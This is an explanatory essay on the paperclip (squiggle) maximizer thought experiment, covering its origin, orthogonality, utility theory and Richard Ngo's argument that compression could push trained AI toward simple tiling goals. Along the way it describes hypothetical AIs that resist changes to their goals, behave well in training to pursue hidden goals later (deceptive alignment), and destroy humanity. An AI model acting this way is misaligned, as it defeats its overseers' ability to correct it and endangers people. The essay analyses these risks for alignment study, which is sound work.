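# Would a misaligned superintelligence pursue one goal or many, and would it matter?

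## The paperclip maximizer and the question of how many goals an AI would have

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Because the AI is far cleverer than any human, it succeeds in turning the Earth, and then as much of space as it can reach, into paperclips and the factories that make them. Everybody dies, because human bodies and the things that keep them alive are made of atoms the AI can use. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who works on the dangers of advanced AI, both used the example in 2003, and writers on those dangers have used it ever since.

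The paperclip maximizer has only one goal, which is to make paperclips. Some people who worry about misaligned AI doubt that a real one would have a single goal. AI companies now make their systems by training, a long process of trial and adjustment, which might leave an AI with a messy mix of drives, much as evolution did with humans. Some people also hope that an AI like that, even if it got rid of us, would leave behind a more valuable universe than one full of paperclips.

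### Some terms

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. A superintelligence is misaligned if its goals are not the ones its makers intended. Saying that such a machine "wants" something describes a pattern in its choices and doesn't imply that it feels anything.

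A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. People easily confuse the two, as in an exchange from February 2004 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. Keith Henson suggested that an AI making paperclips might start to think about what paperclips are for, then switch to plastic, add report covers, and end up making magnetic media instead. Yudkowsky (2004) quoted this suggestion in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* in order to answer it. Henson's prediction would be a good one for an office-supply company, which makes paperclips because customers want their papers held together. But paperclips are the AI's terminal goal, so it doesn't make them in order to hold papers together.

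A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, so that an observer can describe an agent's choices as a search for the highest expected score. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the exact rule for this agent: count the paperclips, and weight each by the number of seconds it lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. In symbols,

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

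where n is the number of paperclips that ever exist and tᵢ is how long the i-th one lasts. A thousand paperclips that last ten seconds each score 10,000. A hundred that last two hundred seconds each score 20,000, so the agent makes the hundred. When it is unsure what will happen it goes by the average, and so it prefers an even chance of three million paperclips to a certainty of one million equally durable ones. The important feature of the rule is that it never flattens out. The billionth paperclip adds as much as the first did, and there is no number at which the agent has enough.

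A paperclip maximizer will seek matter and energy, pursue any science that helps, and try to settle other galaxies, all as instrumental goals. It will also resist any attempt to change what it wants, since a version of itself that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this general pattern instrumental convergence. Agents with very different terminal goals have reason to pursue many of the same means, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals intact.

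Tiling, finally, is filling the available universe with copies of one pattern or a few, the way a floor has tiles.

### Who thought of it

On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people interested in radical technological change. He said the hostile AIs he had in mind would have none of the other qualities under discussion, only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this looks stupid to humans only because of their moral equipment. He gave the example without introducing it.

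Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August of the same year, and put it on his website within days. He wrote that it was "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have a single, completely arbitrary goal, and gave paperclips as his example. The paper cites Yudkowsky on two other matters but credits nobody for the paperclip example.

Yudkowsky's message is more than four months older than Bostrom's talk. That doesn't quite settle who had the idea first, because authors submit conference papers well in advance, and the two men knew each other's work. The press has mostly credited Bostrom, as *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) does. When the podcaster Sam Harris asked Yudkowsky in 2018 who had the idea, Yudkowsky answered "As far as I know, it's me", then allowed that it could still be Bostrom. The exchange is in *Sam Harris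 and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky works. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find a still earlier message that he remembers writing, and nobody seems to have collected. Editors of the wiki on LessWrong, the forum he founded, have at different times credited Bostrom, conversations between the two, and Yudkowsky alone.

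The dated record favours Yudkowsky, narrowly. What matters more is that the two versions came to teach different lessons.

### A foolish goal, or one that nobody chose

In the version most people know, the owner of a paperclip factory gives an AI the foolish goal of making more paperclips. Bostrom's own wording is more careful. He imagined well-meaning programmers who "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", which could include many mistakes besides asking for paperclips. But he did assume that programmers design an AI's goals, and he recommended that they give a superintelligence one explicit, clearly identified top goal. He reasoned that a machine with a friendly top goal would have every reason to keep it.

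Yudkowsky says he meant something else by the example. He told Harris it began as a reply to a view then common among people who looked forward to superintelligence, that we have no business constraining minds greater than ours because whatever they create will surely be worthwhile. He had a good deal of sympathy with this view but thought it rested on a factual error. He worried that the AI would end up with "a randomly rolled utility function", and that the thing scoring highest on it would happen to be a tiny molecular shape that looked like a paperclip. Nobody in this version asks for paperclips, because, in the words of MIRI's transcript, "The people at Google are not dumb enough" to do that. The technical difficulty is getting any particular goal into the machine and keeping it there.

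Modern training makes this second version easier to picture than it was in 2003. Engineers start with a network of billions of numbers, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts those numbers to make the network's output score better. Nobody writes a goal into the machine. If the finished system has goals, they are whichever ones happened to produce high-scoring behaviour during training, and they may not be the ones the engineers intended.

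Researchers call the first kind of mistake an outer alignment failure (the makers specify the wrong goal) and the second an inner alignment failure (the makers specify one goal and the AI acquires another). According to the LessWrong wiki's entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, Yudkowsky has said that he originally intended the lesson to be about inner failure. The evidence for that is largely his own later testimony. The two sentences about paperclips in the March 2003 message fit either reading, and the distinction quite possibly became sharp only afterwards, when training had replaced hand-written goals as the way to build AI.

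He changed the name because the misunderstanding bothered him. Paperclips are a product, so people who hear the word tend to assume that someone asked the AI to make them. A "squiggle" is a small molecular shape that nobody would ask for, because it has no use. A squiggle maximizer is an AI that seeks as many copies as possible of some small pattern with no worth to humans. Some LessWrong users objected to the renaming, and they had a point, because an AI that obeys a bad instruction is a different worry from one that picks up an arbitrary goal in training. The old story is still a decent illustration of the first.

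Either failure can lead to tiling. *Squiggle Maximizer* repeats a 2008 example of Yudkowsky's in which an AI has the goal of increasing the number of smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, and sets about "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces". This is an outer failure, because the makers did ask for smiles. *AI alignment*, Arbital's index of its entries on the subject, calls the oversight "missing the weird alternative", meaning that people asked to think of ways to produce smiles search only among the ways they would like.

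### Which minds are possible

However the AI acquires its goal, the paperclip story depends on a machine being both brilliant and devoted to something pointless. Many people find this hard to accept because they expect anything that clever to notice that its goal is pointless.

Bostrom calls the principle that allows for such a machine the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal goal. The name treats intelligence and goals as axes at right angles on a graph, where nearly every point is a mind that could exist. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows for a few exceptions. A system with very low intelligence might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid probably wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

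In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by supposing that a being from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip people make. People would get very good at making paperclips. They would do the research, and they would still bring in the harvest and defend themselves, because a starved or conquered civilization makes no paperclips. They would want the paperclips only for the reward. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same problems, and the same plans would solve them, so there is no reason for it to be any worse at making them.

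Bostrom's claim that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal seems right as far as it goes. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and be moved by them. Bostrom answers that even if such truths exist, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to grasp them or care about them. His answer relies on defining intelligence narrowly, as planning ability, but that is also the kind of intelligence that makes a machine dangerous.

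The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. In the same conversation with Yudkowsky, Harris relayed the physicist David Deutsch's view that AIs will be something like our descendants and will carry on our values and culture. Deutsch could be right even if the thesis is true, because he is predicting which minds will exist. The thesis also doesn't imply that every mind keeps its goals as it gets smarter. Yudkowsky thinks that humans don't, and that the paperclip maximizer is a kind of agent that does.

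Bostrom also remarks that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a particular island, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That may be so, but this is a claim about what is easy to build, and it needs an argument that the orthogonality thesis does not provide.

### What the paperclips stand for

Yudkowsky has said that his warning doesn't depend on the squiggles being small or simple. It would still hold if the AI built giant mechanical clocks, or nickel squiggles the size of a solar system. He does guess that the squiggles would be small, because an AI that scores a point per object would score more by making objects that take fewer resources. When asked, he put the chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles at about one in four, but said he had never considered the question before and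 could be off by a factor of ten or even a hundred. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if the AI's goals turned out to be far more complicated than human ones.

Yudkowsky says the example depends on the product having no value even from a very cosmopolitan standpoint, meaning one that gives weight to minds and ways of life very unlike our own. Somebody who takes this standpoint doesn't need the future to contain humans, or anything a person today would recognise, and accepts that strange beings doing incomprehensible things might be living well. Yudkowsky claims that paperclips fail even this generous test, however long one considers them. They stand in for whatever a misaligned superintelligence would really make, and he predicts that the real product would fail too.

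That is a much stronger claim than that the AI would be dangerous, and people often confuse the two when they argue about how many goals an AI would have. At a panel in January 2026, which Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) summarises, Yudkowsky said that an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, would look the same to you as an AI with one. He pointed out that Bill Gates wants many things and still isn't going to give you a billion dollars. This is hard to fault as an answer to somebody who hopes to survive, but it leaves open whether the thousand objectives would produce something worth having after we were gone.

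Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist on the same panel, pressed on that point. He said natural selection favours only the spread of genes, and it "totally lost control" of humans, who turned out far richer than anything it was selecting for. Perhaps AI could go the same way. Yudkowsky replied that nature is wonderful but also pretty horrifying, and that he would rather not bet on a blind process. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, extends the idea to a society of paperclip-making machines. He imagines them forming lasting partnerships and communities, developing some counterpart of love and hatred, and wondering whether there is iron beyond the solar system. He thinks this depends on whether a central authority keeps enforcing paperclip production. Without one, natural selection would take over among the machines.

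Sandberg and Arun both describe a future that turned out richer than the goal it started from. Yudkowsky's thousand objectives neither rule out nor guarantee such a future. An AI with many goals could still fill space with very few kinds of thing, or with endless variety that mattered to nobody. Three questions therefore need separate answers: how many goals training would produce, what an AI would build with them, and what that would be worth.

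## What it means for an AI to have one goal

People who find the paperclip story far-fetched often complain that it assumes a "monomaniacal" machine. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made this complaint in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", dated 26 January 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He called the idea that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" a hidden assumption. Yudkowsky, who has answered this kind of complaint several times, says that the number of things a superintelligence wants makes no difference.

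The two positions are about somewhat different things. "Single", "coherent" and "narrow" are different properties, and an AI could have any one of them without the other two. People who call an AI "monomaniacal" often also mean that its goals never change and that it cares about nothing else.

### Five properties

The plainest meaning of "one goal" is a utility function with few terms. Write the function as

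U = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

where each f measures how much there is of one kind of thing, each w is a weight, and k is the number of terms. The paperclip maximizer has k = 1. Yudkowsky's example of a richer AI gets 2 points per paperclip, 3 per staple and 1,000 per giant mechanical clock, with about a hundred more terms after that. The count is a little arbitrary, because somebody could invent a unit called the fastener, covering both paperclips and staples, and call it one thing. It means something only once people agree on what the kinds are.

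A goal with a single term can still be complex. An AI might want as many copies as possible of one particular string of ten billion random digits, and nobody could state that goal without writing out the digits. The number of terms in a goal is therefore separate from the length of its description, which computer scientists measure by the length of the shortest program that would compute the score. A goal with many terms can also have a short description. Suppose an AI gets one point for each prime number below a billion for which a heap of exactly that many dust specks exists somewhere. That goal has about fifty million terms, but it can be described in one sentence.

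An agent makes consistent trade-offs if all its choices, including those between gambles, fit a single ranking. An AI with Yudkowsky's weights would be indifferent between 1,500 paperclips and 1,000 staples, and between 1,000 staples and three clocks. To be consistent, it must also be indifferent between 1,500 paperclips and three clocks. Wanting only one thing doesn't guarantee consistency. A gambler who wants only money may still accept a bet described as a chance of winning and refuse the same bet described as a chance of losing.

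An agent has the same goals across contexts if it would give an outcome the same score whatever situation it was in. Such an agent can still want to make different things at different times. Suppose an AI has the fixed goal of making paperclips on weekdays and staples at weekends. On Friday it sets some wire aside, because it already values the staples it will make on Saturday. A second AI wants only paperclips until midnight on Friday and only staples afterwards. It uses up all the wire on Friday, and if it foresees the change in its goals, it may try to prevent it. The two AIs would be indistinguishable on an ordinary Tuesday, but only the second has goals that vary with context.

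At least one of Yudkowsky's critics uses "monomaniacal" for this property. He agrees that the number of things an AI wants is irrelevant, but predicts that trained AIs will have values that shift with their circumstances. An agent can also make consistent trade-offs without having fixed goals, like the AI that uses up the wire, which is perfectly consistent at any given moment. Another agent could have fixed goals but make inconsistent trade-offs, if every day it preferred paperclips to staples, staples to clocks, and clocks to paperclips.

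Lastly, an agent is indifferent to everything outside its list if it always gives the same score to two worlds that match on every listed thing. It may still pay close attention to unlisted things as tools, raw material or threats. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables that describe the world, an optimizer will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". One of those variables may be something people care about, like the amount of oxygen in the air.

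*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that Russell's claim isn't obviously true in every case. If the AI pushes its k variables to values that would never occur naturally, the other variables probably do move a long way. They might not if the AI only has to keep the k variables at plausible values. But as the post's title indicates, an AI that works hard to stop a quantity from fluctuating can be dangerous too. So the danger comes from indifference combined with strong optimization.

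An AI with many goals can be indifferent to more things than an AI with one. An AI could have a hundred goals that were hard to state, badly ordered and always shifting, and still be indifferent to everything else. But an AI with one simple, consistent, permanent goal might not be indifferent to anything. For example, if its goal were to keep the world as close as possible to the way it was on 1 January 2026, everything in the world would matter to that goal.

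### One function can hold many wants

Writers on AI often say that a rational agent "maximizes a utility function". This means only that the agent's trade-offs are consistent, although the singular "function" makes it sound as if the agent has a single aim.

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the exact conditions under which outcomes can be scored so that an agent always prefers the option with the higher expected score. The agent must be able to compare any two options (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). If it ranks B between A and C, it must find some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B (continuity). Adding the same chance of some third outcome to both options must not reverse its preference between them (independence).

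The method for finding the scores shows why this is so. If the best prize on offer to an AI with Yudkowsky's weights is one giant clock and the worst is nothing, the clock scores 1 and getting nothing scores 0. The score of any other prize is the chance of a clock that the AI would consider exactly as good. A hundred staples are worth 300 points to this AI and a clock is worth 1,000, so it would be equally content with the staples or a 30 per cent chance of the clock, and the staples score 0.3. By the same method, a hundred paperclips score 0.2.

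The AI might also be offered a coin toss that gives it the staples on heads and the paperclips on tails. Independence lets us replace each prize with the matching chance of a clock, so the toss is as good as a 25 per cent chance of a clock (½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.2). We can convert every gamble into an equivalent chance of a clock in this way, and the AI picks the gamble with the highest equivalent chance.

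An observer can measure how much an AI wants paperclips and staples on a single scale, with a clock as the top prize. The AI still wants both paperclips and staples, and the observer could have chosen a different prize. The same procedure would work on a person who wanted friendship, music, good food and a hundred other things, as long as the person traded them off consistently. So knowing that an agent maximizes one function doesn't tell us how many things it wants.

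The theory is also less demanding than it sounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the formal theory allows the chances to be either known odds, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, or the agent's own degrees of belief. The agent doesn't have to be a perfect planner either. In his Arbital entry on the paperclip maximizer, Yudkowsky requires only that when the machine has worked out the consequences of two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to score higher.

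Completeness is more doubtful. A student may be unable to rank a career in law against a career in music. If a slightly higher salary for the lawyer doesn't decide it, the student can't have thought the two careers exactly equal either. *Decision Theory*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, explains that whether this violates completeness depends on what a preference is. If preferences are choices, every agent that has to choose satisfies completeness. If they are judgments about which option is better, as most philosophers think, an agent can have no preference between two options and not consider them equal. An AI that always produces some output would satisfy completeness in the first sense whatever was going on inside it, so satisfying it is rather weak evidence about what the AI wants.

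An observer can also fit a utility function to any behaviour by dividing outcomes finely enough, but a function fitted this way predicts nothing. Take an agent that prefers paperclips to staples, staples to clocks and clocks to paperclips. No set of scores fits these preferences, since paperclips would have to score higher than themselves. (A trader could drain such an agent's savings by charging it for each swap in the cycle.) But a function does fit if the observer treats "paperclips, when staples were the alternative" and "paperclips, when clocks were the alternative" as different outcomes. *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments*, a discussion on LessWrong, sensibly holds that a utility function is meant to be a compact description, which takes far fewer words to state than a list of the agent's preferences. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee that a compact description exists.

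### Five cases

The distinctions are easier to judge with particular agents. A hedonic utilitarian holds that pleasure is the only good and that more of it is always better. The chess program in the table is modelled on Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue scored positions by adding up about 8,000 features. The AI with a hundred wants is the one Yudkowsky describes, so it has the consistency and fixed goals he assumes.

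| Agent | Few terms | Short description | Consistent trade-offs | Same in every context | Indifferent to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human being | No | No | Roughly, at best | No | Mostly |
| Strict hedonic utilitarian | Yes | Yes, if pleasure is easy to define | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Builder of giant clocks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program | Thousands in its scoring, one in its aim | Only its aim | Yes | Yes, within chess | Yes |
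| AI with a hundred wants | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chess program is the hardest case. Its scoring rule has terms for open files and safe kings, and a human player might say it "likes" both. These terms are instrumental because they estimate the chance of winning. The programmers could replace them all with new ones worked out from the rules of chess and the aim of checkmate. A different machine could have well-placed bishops as a terminal goal, and would rather lose with them than win without them. Both machines could contain the same 8,000 numbers. We could tell them apart by offering each a scoring rule that estimates the chance of winning better but ignores bishops, since only a machine whose goal is to win would accept it. Counting the parts inside an AI therefore doesn't reveal how many terminal goals it has.

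The utilitarian and the clock builder match on all five properties. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this comparison in an essay in his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". A strict utilitarian with enough power would find human bodies an inefficient use of atoms and turn them into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everybody would die, just as they would if the agent made paperclips. If a universe of hedonium is better than a universe of clocks, it must be because pleasure is worth more than clocks, not because the agents' goals are structured differently.

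Humans are mostly, but not completely, indifferent to things outside their own list of goals, because that list includes some concern for what others want. Carlsmith argues that nice people give weight to what others want simply because the others want it. He imagines a sect of humans who spend nearly all their spare money on paperclips and fill their garages with them, but who are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding. Their neighbours have nothing to fear, because although the sect's dominant interest is as pointless as the maximizer's, its members also care whether a neighbour wants their house knocked down. An agent like that can take on new concerns just by meeting somebody who has them.

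### Yudkowsky's reply to the critics

Some parts of Yudkowsky's reply are more secure than others. The most secure is his remark that he and others talked about a superintelligence with one want because it made the mechanics easier to explain. There's no reason to doubt this. It's simpler to say that the AI compares actions by the expected number of paperclips than to list a hundred weighted terms, each levelling off at its own rate. An agent with a hundred terms compares actions by the same method as an agent with one, but does more arithmetic.

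A bolder claim is that an AI that wants two things, or a hundred, would produce "exactly the same results" as an AI that wants one. This holds up fairly well as a prediction about how the AI would treat humans. In Russell's terms, raising k (the number of variables the AI's objective depends on) from 1 to 100 hardly matters when n (the total number of variables) is astronomically large, unless human welfare is among the hundred. An AI that wants staples and clocks as well as paperclips has more uses for the atoms in human bodies and no more reason to spare humans.

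But the prediction draws on the last three columns of the table. It assumes that the AI makes consistent trade-offs, keeps its goals from one situation to the next, and is indifferent to anything not on the list. Someone who doubts these assumptions isn't making the mistake of counting goals. In his reply, Yudkowsky deals well with Amodei's word "single" but doesn't address "coherent". An AI that wanted to be rid of humanity for only a few days might still be very dangerous, but showing that would take a different argument.

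Yudkowsky also denies that such an AI would be monomaniacal in any special sense. A creature that cared only about sorting dust into heaps with a prime number of specks would find humans bafflingly obsessed with human things, and no argument it could offer would persuade them to take up dust-sorting. Humans want many things, but that doesn't help the creature, because prime heaps aren't among them. In the same way, an AI with a thousand wants could be unmoved by anything people said to it.

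This argument works against anyone who pictures the AI as a human fanatic who might calm down, but the comparison is not exact. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, refers to the book's parable about aliens who care about the correct number of stones in a nest. The page concedes that, now the parable is in print, at least one human will probably carry forty-one stones into the house just to prove that human values are diverse. So humans can care a little about almost anything, and a critic could hope that an AI would care a little about us. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with partly humanlike values doesn't thereby have the full set of human values at a low weight, to be acted on once its other wants are satisfied. To give us anything at all, it would have to care about us in precisely the right way. That's a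 fair answer, but in giving it they concede that what an AI values, and exactly how those values are specified, can matter a great deal.

For Yudkowsky, the essential part of the argument is that none of the things the AI wants are "galaxies full of fun-having sentient beings who care about each other". He adds that a hundred arbitrary terms have practically no better chance than one of including such a thing, and compares them to monkeys typing Shakespeare. These premises are about the worth of the outcome, and "exactly the same results" has to be read that way too. A universe of clocks, staples and ninety-eight other products is physically quite different from a universe of paperclips, so the results are the same only in that both are worthless, if they are.

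Carlsmith, too, distinguishes how good the outcome is from how dangerous the AI is to humans. His strict utilitarian would kill everyone and, if hedonists are right about what is good, create the best possible universe.

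## The argument that training leads to simple goals

Nobody trains an AI to make squiggles, so people who expect a superintelligence to want them have to explain where the goal would come from. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, offered an explanation in 2024. He started from the idea that intelligent minds compress what they know, then argued that the pressure to compress would also act on an AI's goals and that the simplest goals resemble squiggle maximization. If so, an AI's goals would move closer to squiggle maximization as it got smarter.

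Ngo presented this argument without endorsing it. He described it as the version of Yudkowsky's argument for inner misalignment that he wished he'd had a few years earlier. He didn't claim that Yudkowsky would accept it, and Yudkowsky disagreed with the emphasis on compression. Ngo also didn't claim that a superintelligence would have only one goal. He wrote in the comments that the argument works equally well for an AI with many goals, and that he wanted to explain why any of them would involve tiling the universe.

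### Intelligence as compression

Ngo defines intelligence as the ability to discover patterns in the world and use them. Someone who recognises a cat in a grid of pixels can remember "cat", plus a few odd details, instead of the colour of every pixel. File-compression programs save space in roughly the same way. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has long held that intelligence is largely a matter of compression, and he created a prize for compressing text. Ngo thinks the success of AI systems that learn by predicting their training data has vindicated Hutter.

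Ngo doesn't commit to a particular mechanism. Scientists make breakthroughs alone, in arguments with colleagues and occasionally in dreams, but successful science always ends with a short theory that covers many observations. He infers from this that strong forces of some kind will compress a superintelligence's representations, meaning whatever inside it stands for things in the world. Because an AI has to represent its goals somehow, he assumes that the same forces will compress its goals too. Most of the objections are to this assumption.

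### Which goals are simplest

Ngo suggests that the simplest goals are decomposable and broad in scope. A goal is decomposable if its score is the sum of separate scores for small parts of the outcome. For a fully decomposable goal,

U = Σ p(w) · u(w, r, t)

where the sum runs over every possible world w, every small region of space r and every moment t. Here p(w) is the probability of the world, and u scores what is in one region at one moment.

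An AI that wants squiggles has a goal that is decomposable over space. It can count the squiggles in each cubic metre separately and add up the counts. An architect who wants a symmetrical city can't judge each part separately, because whether a tower on the left is an improvement depends on what stands on the right.

The paperclip maximizer's rule is also decomposable over time, since it gives one point for every second that each paperclip exists. The goal of having a life that keeps getting better is not decomposable in this way, because the value of each year depends on how good the previous year was.

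Decomposability over possible worlds means that the agent scores each possible world separately, weights each score by that world's probability and adds up the results. A cautious agent can still do this, as a reader pointed out after Ngo suggested that it might not. Suppose an AI's score is the square root of the number of squiggles. It prefers 36 squiggles for certain, which score 6, to an even chance of 100 or none, which scores 5 on average. This AI is cautious, since the gamble would yield 50 squiggles on average, but it still scores each world separately. An agent would break the rule if it gave extra weight to whichever world was worst, because how much each world counted would then depend on the others.

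Ngo thinks decomposable goals are simple because they need only a rule for small pieces and can ignore how the pieces interact. But decomposability doesn't limit the number of goals. Yudkowsky's AI with two points per paperclip, three per staple and a hundred more terms has a perfectly decomposable goal. Some goals that aren't decomposable are also short. "Make as many different kinds of thing as possible" takes nine words, though somebody would have to define "kinds". The goal isn't decomposable because a new object scores only if nothing like it exists elsewhere.

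A broad goal has no tight limits on where it applies. An AI that wanted squiggles only in a certain room would have little use for more resources once the room was full. But "room" is a human concept with many awkward cases, such as doorways, cupboards and knocked-down walls. Ngo thinks it would be simpler to define the boundary scientifically, as "on this planet" or "in our lightcone" (the region that something travelling no faster than light could reach). He originally proposed goals with no limit at all, until Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate the conditions for rational choice. The problem comes from gambles such as a half chance of 2 points, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8 and so on, where the expected score is infinite because each possibility adds one point.

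Ngo admits that his claims about which goals are simple are vague and speculative. One reader thought he was describing what is simple for someone looking at the universe from outside. A goal about how matter is arranged across a lightcone may not be simple for an AI, which takes in and puts out digital data.

### How many values could become one

Training would seem to prevent the drift towards squiggles. If an AI made squiggles when it should have been writing software, it would get low scores, and gradient descent would change it. Ngo's answer is deceptive alignment, in which an AI that understands it is in training may behave well so that people will trust it and it can pursue its real goal later.

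Nearly any broad goal gives an AI this reason to behave, so we can learn very little about which goal it has from its behaviour in training. Engineers usually add regularization, a pressure on the network to stay simple, and people often hope this will gradually remove a hidden goal. Ngo thinks it could instead introduce one. If every goal leads to the same good behaviour, regularization can replace a complicated goal with a simpler one without reducing the reward. An AI could start out aligned and become steadily less so without any change in its behaviour.

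Ngo's 2023 post *Value systematization* had already described how complex goals might turn into simple ones. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to see them as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values. Scientists do something similar with beliefs, as when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

His main example is moral philosophers who become utilitarians. They start with much the same intuitions about honesty, dignity and kindness as everyone else. They look for one principle that covers these intuitions and settle on maximizing welfare. Honesty then matters to them only because it usually increases welfare, and they may start to lie when it doesn't. They still behave like other people in ordinary situations, but they can reach very different conclusions in unusual cases.

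Utilitarians can also simplify the idea of welfare. Some keep a list of several good things, such as knowledge and friendship. Preference utilitarians count only whether people get what they want, even if what they want seems pointless. Hedonic utilitarians count only pleasure. The most extreme don't care whether a human mind feels the pleasure, and they would fill the universe with hedonium. If scientists ever find the smallest brain circuit that produces pleasure, that circuit will be the hedonists' equivalent of the squiggle. Ngo says the squiggle hypothesis is, in a sense, that AIs will end up with the motives of extreme hedonists, for similar reasons, but with something even less appealing in place of pleasure.

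Systematization can reduce the number of an agent's values as well as their complexity. Suppose an AI has ten values, and nine of them become special cases of one broad principle. The tenth now takes up a large share of the description of what the AI wants, so simplicity favours dropping it. Ngo classes this as "value concretization", in which an agent's values get narrower.

The philosophers show that a mind can go from many values to one, but they are poor evidence that most minds would, since most moral philosophers aren't hedonic utilitarians. Ngo writes that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism correlates strongly with intelligence, which he finds somewhat worrying. But a reader of the 2023 post pointed to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that the habit of grounding all of morality in harm and care is strongest among educated Westerners, so people may pick it up from their schooling.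 Ngo also points out that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, and warns that AIs may systematize much less than humans do.

Another reader of that post doubted that an agent would have any reason to replace its values. An AI that cares about Alice and Bob might notice that a growing economy is good for both of them, and use growth as a measure when it makes large plans, but it would still care about growth only for their sake. Ngo replied that most values are much less definite than this. A person may think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley onto one man instead of five, and wrong to push a man onto the track to save five. If the same person sees no moral difference between using a lever and using their hands, they have no settled answer in the next case, and systematizing their values would give them one. That is a good reason for an AI to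 systematize its values, but it could do so to a great extent and still have several.

### A shorter description of the same goal

One of Ngo's most persistent critics on LessWrong accepted nearly all of the argument about compression but rejected its conclusion. He imagined an AI whose goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. As the AI gets smarter, it learns what an even number is and can represent its goal more briefly as "pick an even number". It still accepts exactly the same numbers, so its goal hasn't changed. In the same way, a superintelligence might need very few bits to represent a goal that humans would take volumes to write down, but this would give it no reason to start making squiggles.

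Ngo replied that goals don't always survive translation into a better set of concepts. Someone who believes the Earth is flat might want to reach its edge. Once they learn that it is round, they could keep that goal only by inventing an elaborate imaginary world with different laws of physics, where all the photographs from space are fakes. They would more naturally adopt a similar goal that makes sense, like going into space, reaching the poles or exploring places no one has been. Several old goals may turn into the same new one, so an agent that learns a lot could end up with fewer goals.

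He thinks the same thing happens, less dramatically, to goals that are merely messy. Suppose an agent's goal involves air, which it takes to be a basic substance. It then learns that air is a mixture of gases, mostly nitrogen and oxygen. It now has to decide whether air still counts as air if the mixture is slightly different or the pressure is very different. It could decide a long list of such cases one by one, or start caring about gases in general.

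The critic still expected most goals to change only slightly, which seems right for goals like the even numbers, where better concepts don't change any of the cases. Ngo's reply is convincing when the old concept was a mistake. It shows that goals can shift as an agent learns, but not that they shift towards the simplest goal available. The flat-earther who takes up space travel, for example, hasn't moved any closer to squiggles.

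Comparisons between animals also seem to count against Ngo's argument. Another reader pointed out that a dog is smarter than a paramecium and appears to want more things, and that a human wants more things than a dog. The reader added that the mathematician Terence Tao has goals, such as proving particular theorems, that most people couldn't understand. Greater intelligence may shorten the description of any one goal, but it may also let a mind want things it couldn't have wanted before. Some of these new goals will be simple and others won't, so the whole collection could easily grow.

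### From simplicity to systematicity

In a second post, Ngo raised several objections to the argument, and one of them, that heavily compressed knowledge is slow to use, led him to revise it. In theory, someone could derive all of chemistry from the Standard Model of particle physics, but that would be a slow way to find out whether two cleaning products are safe to mix. Humans and language models both store huge numbers of separate facts for quick use. Even a superintelligence would save time by storing facts it could derive.

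So Ngo replaced simplicity with what he calls systematicity. A mind is systematic to the extent that its representations form a hierarchy, in which it could derive the ones at the bottom from a few simple ones at the top. He imagines a park ranger who knows thousands of facts about the animals in the park and then learns the theory of evolution. The ranger still remembers the facts, and now has to remember the theory as well. But the theory lets the ranger fit the facts into categories such as costly signalling, and make better guesses about an animal that has just moved into the park. Ngo compares a simple mind to a company with few employees, and a systematic mind to a company with few competing power blocs.

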